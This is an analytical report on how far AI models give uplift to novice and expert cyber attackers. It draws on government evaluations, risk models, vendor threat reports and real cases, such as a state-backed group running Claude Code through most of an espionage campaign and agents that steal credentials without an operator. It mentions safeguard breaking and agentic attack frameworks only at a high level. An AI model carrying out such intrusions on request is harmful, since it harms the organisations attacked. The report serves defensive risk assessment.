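Safeguards probably hold novices back more than experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that breaking the safeguards of one model took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking those of another released six months earlier. But AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. A state-backed group can pay specialists to find them, while a novice has to wait for somebody to share a method that still works. Safeguards may therefore give skilled attackers an advantage that the formula at the start of this section doesn't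 include.

Open-weight models weaken that advantage, because their developers can't monitor users or close their accounts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, so that lag suggests open models should reach that level between August and December 2026. This estimate is rough, because the lag in hacking may differ from the lag in general ability. The NCSC expects open models to reach roughly the Astra models' cyber capability during 2027.

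In late November the NCSC said attackers were combining ready-made agent software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The resellers provide unauthorised access to commercial models, so some attackers don't have to wait for open models to catch up, and a company's restrictions don't fully determine who can use its products.

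### Turning test scores into estimates of harm

Test scores measure ability, but the danger also depends on how many people use that ability and what they do with it. SaferAI, a research organisation, tried to estimate this in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Its nine risk models each describe one type of attack, and each combines four factors:

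expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first choose a scenario, such as ransomware from a capable criminal group, and divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The chance of success depends on how likely the attacker is to get through these steps. The researchers then estimate all four factors for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on threat intelligence, past cases and an expert's review.

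The risk estimates account for AI capability using two benchmarks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses flaws in real software. Experts estimate, as a range, how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws values from those ranges and calculates the resulting harm, which produces a spread of possible results instead of a single number.

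An invented example shows how modest changes accumulate:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 | 1.3 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $25.7 million | 2.6 |

The uncertainties also accumulate. Suppose each of the four ratios could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. If the errors are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale around each estimate, the combined result could be wrong by a factor of about 4. AI would then multiply harm by somewhere between 0.6 and 10, so it might even reduce harm. If the experts' estimates tend to be all too high or all too low, the range is far wider.

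Most of the estimates of AI's effects rest on judgement. Nine security experts estimated the effects for a single scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The simulated experts roughly matched the humans on chances of success, but they often gave much lower estimates of how far AI would increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage. An influx of novices would show up in the number of attackers, so this disagreement matters for judging which skill levels gain from AI.

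In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated harm was higher with the AI of 2025 than without it. The estimates showed no consistent tendency for AI to help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. These results are based on informed guesses, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The estimates are also least reliable for the most capable AI models, because as benchmark tasks got harder, the human experts' estimates varied more and the simulated experts' estimates fell further below them.

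Google DeepMind's method requires fewer guesses. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical attack chains and looked for the bottlenecks in each. They considered how much time, labour and expert knowledge the stages of an attack require, how hard the attack is to repeat on more targets, and whether AI reduces these demands.

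Suppose an attack takes an expert 100 hours, 80 of which go to finding a usable flaw. Halving the search time saves 40 hours, while halving the time for everything else saves only 10. A novice may be unable to find the flaw at all, in which case speeding up the other stages would not make the attack possible.

Rodriguez and colleagues then wrote 50 challenges covering different stages of an attack and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 12, including 8 of the 10 in the two easiest categories and none of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI at the time gave attackers more speed and scale but not disruptive new abilities. That result is badly out of date. They also thought that evaluators paid too little attention to how AI might help attackers avoid detection and keep their access, and that criticism still applies.

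If breaking into a hardened network costs $168 in computing, the bottleneck may now be staying hidden and turning access into money or intelligence, which Zero Energy did not test. Established criminals and state-backed groups already have people who can do that. Novices generally don't, so how much they gain will depend on whether agents can do those jobs too.

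## Records of real attacks by beginners, criminals and states

Records of real attacks cover steps that simulated networks leave out, such as staying hidden and turning access into money or intelligence. But unlike the trials, these records have no control group.

### A year of banned accounts

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of the accounts (67.3%) used AI to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading through a network after breaking into it.

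The least skilled attackers used AI for about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled for about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That may be true, but the counts include techniques that didn't work. A beginner who asks for a finished piece of malware could also add several techniques to the count with one request, without having heard of any of them. Nobody knows how many techniques the same people used before they had AI.

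The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the risk score adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly without a known victim. They describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case is, not predictions of whether an attack will succeed, so higher scores do not necessarily mean more uplift.

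They also found a correlation of only 0.28 between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the score, so skill accounts for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in how worrying the accounts otherwise looked. But the most skilled attackers may be better at avoiding bans, and their absence from the data could make the link look weaker than it is.

Selection is also a problem for the 33% and 56% figures. The 832 accounts include only the banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers use Claude in both halves of the year. If Anthropic catches and documents 20% of each group in the first half, 33% of its cases are higher-risk. If it catches and documents 50% of the higher-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group in the second half, the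 share rises to 56%, even though the attackers haven't changed.

Some of the rise is probably real, because detection would have had to improve enormously to produce all of it. Requests also moved towards later stages of an attack. Searches for valid accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% between the two halves, while phishing fell by 8.6%. A real change in behaviour could explain this shift, but so could catching more high-risk attackers, so it is not independent evidence that behaviour changed.

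### What attackers' own logs show about skill

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. Its researchers studied prompt logs and project files from attackers who used programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Beginners built malicious tools that technically worked, but they struggled to repair or improve them. Skilled attackers built effective systems for breaking into networks or for finding one unknown flaw after another.

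The cases vary a good deal:

| Attacker's skill, as Talos judged it | What AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little understanding of programming | Wrote a tool for flooding targets with traffic | A basic tool that the attacker had trouble getting to work properly |
| Junior to intermediate in security, weaker at programming | Ran more than 500 commands and wrote attack code | About 1.9 million password guesses in one attempt, with no successful login |
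| Intermediate at running attacks, novice to intermediate at programming | Helped turn public research on a known flaw into a system for stealing credentials | A list of 9,180 possible targets, and data from 54 |

The 54 targets are about 0.6% of the list. That success rate is good enough for an attacker who doesn't care which companies they break into, though it would be poor for someone attacking one particular company.

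AI seems to have been particularly useful to people who already had some of the necessary skills. One operator of a bulk email scheme understood mail delivery well but was a weak programmer. AI built and ran the platform, often badly, and the operator repeatedly noticed implausible delivery figures and told it to find the fault. Cisco Talos judged that AI had significantly expanded this person's reach. A complete beginner might have believed the figures, while an expert programmer would have needed less help. People with this middle level of skill also seemed likely to benefit most from the almost-successful attempts of 2024's models.

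This evidence doesn't show that experts gain more than beginners, because the logs record how well people did with AI, not how much AI improved their results. The researchers also judged skill partly from the same logs, so attackers who got poor results would tend to be rated as unskilled.

The sample leans towards careless attackers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that attackers had exposed the material online by accident, which a competent state-backed group is less likely to do. So the evidence about beginners is probably better than the evidence about the best attackers.

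The two studies don't really contradict each other. Anthropic mostly counted what people used AI to attempt, while Talos looked at the results. Beginners could now attempt nearly the same range of things as experts but achieve much less.

### A low-skilled attacker

In 2026, Amazon described an attacker who had used AI to break into FortiGate firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. The victims were in dozens of countries and had little in common except that their firewalls were reachable from the internet. TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* reports that AI helped the attacker get into several victims' Active Directory, the system that manages user accounts on many company networks. The attacker then stole password databases and targeted backup systems, possibly to prepare for ransomware.

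When the attacker met stronger defences, they moved on to an easier target. Amazon said their advantage lay in "AI-augmented efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill". Trying many targets can make up for a lack of skill. If one device in 200 is badly protected, an attacker who tries ten will probably find none, while one who tries 10,000 will find about 50.

Of these cases, this one best supports the view that AI helps low-skilled people, because the attacker got well past the first stage. It isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how far the attacker would have got with ready-made tools. The attacker may also have been slightly more skilled than "novice" suggests, since they got into the account systems of several organisations, although they had help.

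### Criminals

Google's September 2026 report describes a criminal who stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker, who was probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then built a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents scanned for targets, collected credentials and fixed their own technical problems without an operator. CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of 2026.

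Accounts differ on whether a person or AI made the initial break-in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that AI agents did, which would leave considerably less for the criminal to do. If SiliconANGLE's version is right, a person provided the access before AI did the rest, so the AI would not have helped someone who couldn't get into the cloud system.

Criminals have long stolen credentials in bulk, and ordinary scripts can scan thousands of targets in six hours. In this case, though, nobody had to repair the scripts when they broke, which is newer. This saves a competent criminal time, and it might be essential to someone who can't repair a script. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that one can assume all attackers use AI and that "their operations have benefited". He is probably right, but this case doesn't show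 how large the benefit is.

There is also some evidence that AI helps with more advanced work. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, describes the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw for which no fix exists. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented this.

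### A state-backed group

The best-known state-backed case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, connected Claude Code to open-source security testing tools and had it carry out most stages of the attack. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, according to Guru and colleagues. Anthropic said that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a few key moments.

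Outside researchers doubted this account, and the percentage is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. If an agent runs 900 commands and people run 100, AI has done 90% of the work by one measure, but the people may have made every important decision. Conventional scanners also run thousands of commands by themselves, so running most of the commands does not mean a tool did most of the work of spying.

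If the figure does refer to working time, people who do only 10 to 20% of the work on each operation could run five to ten times as many operations. That assumes the AI's share would otherwise have taken staff time, and that the group has enough targets worth attacking. The uplift would be in scale, because a state-backed group could probably have done the same things with more people.

The group used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that Anthropic rated as low risk. Anthropic instead attributes the danger to the software that the group built around the model, which let it link one stage of an attack to the next. Building such software took skill in 2025, which gave well-staffed groups an advantage.

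### What the UK's security agency expected

The UK's NCSC forecast the effect of AI on different attackers in January 2024, long before any of these cases. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* graded the expected uplift over two years on a scale that runs from minimal to moderate, then plain "uplift", then significant:

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, organised criminals and firms selling to states | Less skilled criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists |
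|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

In the forecast, beginners get the largest gains at the start of an attack and none in the middle. The forecast is not entirely consistent about malware and exploits. In the table, the least skilled group gets more help with these than organised criminals do, but in the text, any uplift is expected to go to attackers who are already capable.

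The NCSC's forecast for phishing has held up well. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 considered AI very likely to have contributed to the growth of phishing. The forecast's weakest entry is "none" for beginners' lateral movement. The FortiGate attacker got deep into several networks in 2026, and Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skilled attackers using AI for live operations between September 2025 and March 2026. The NCSC did assume no major breakthrough in AI, though, and the FortiGate case came at about the end of the two-year forecast period.

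In May 2025, the NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced attacks. It expected skilled criminals to sell AI tools as a service, which would help beginners "from a low base" with opportunistic spying and disruption. It also thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain necessary. The Zero Energy result of December 2026 makes that prediction look doubtful, although the network had no active defender.

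### The rise since September 2026

Beginners did get better tools, from security developers as well as from criminals. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November 2026, warns about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model plan an attack, run hacking tools, read the results and choose the next step. Developers made these frameworks for authorised security testing. A year earlier, GTG-1002 had to build roughly this kind of system for itself.

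Martin reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The best-known framework for such attacks is Artex, which was reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, so groups with very different levels of skill now have access to the same tool.

*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses, including passwords left in published code, default passwords and badly configured systems. The agency also thought that the hacking tools the agents run gave a typical attacker nothing they couldn't already get. But the agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough, and learned immediately from failed attempts.

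Typical attackers mostly gain speed and lower costs. But a beginner who could download a scanner without understanding its output gains a new ability when an agent interprets that output, even if every tool involved is ten years old. The NCSC's description therefore fits both more activity by existing criminals and new activity by beginners, and the NCSC has not published figures that would separate the two.

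The attacks are also noisy because agents try everything they find and generate a lot of traffic, so defenders can detect them fairly easily. A skilled operator might know how to make an agent quieter. Experts would then get caught less, so this advantage would be hard to see in the records.

### Why incident counts can't settle the question

The counts also depend on how noticeable the attacks are. If half of the attackers switch to tools that defenders notice three times as often, the number of recorded attacks doubles even though the number of actual attacks stays the same. Publicity about Artex also gives investigators something specific to look for. The rise the NCSC reports is probably real, given how cheap and available the frameworks are, but its size is uncertain.

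Older figures are a reason for caution, because the number of major incidents the NCSC handles doesn't closely follow AI capability. The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. The count more than doubled while AI agents were still much weaker. The rate then held fairly steady at about four a week into 2026, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The models improved a great deal over that period.

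Although the total held steady, the mix of attackers changed. By the time of that 2026 report, most of the incidents were traced to foreign governments rather than criminals. States may have been gaining more from AI, but international tensions or better tracing of attacks to governments could equally explain the change.

The share of breaches that begin with an exploited vulnerability can rise even when the number of such breaches does not. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites Verizon's finding that this share rose from 20% to 31% in a year, in support of the idea that AI is making attackers more dangerous. But if 20 out of 100 breaches began this way and the other 80 fell to about 45, the share would reach 31% with no increase in exploitation. Serious flaws in a few widely used products could also raise the share, regardless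 of who wrote the exploits.

A lack of recorded attacks is also hard to interpret. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. A month later, PHP, a programming language that runs most websites, received emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Many people feared mass exploitation. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

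There may have been few known successful attacks on the PHP flaws because defenders reacted quickly, because the flaws were hard to exploit at scale, or because careful attackers had not been noticed yet. The low number therefore doesn't show that AI gave attackers little help. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, and fixes were available within days of the alarm.
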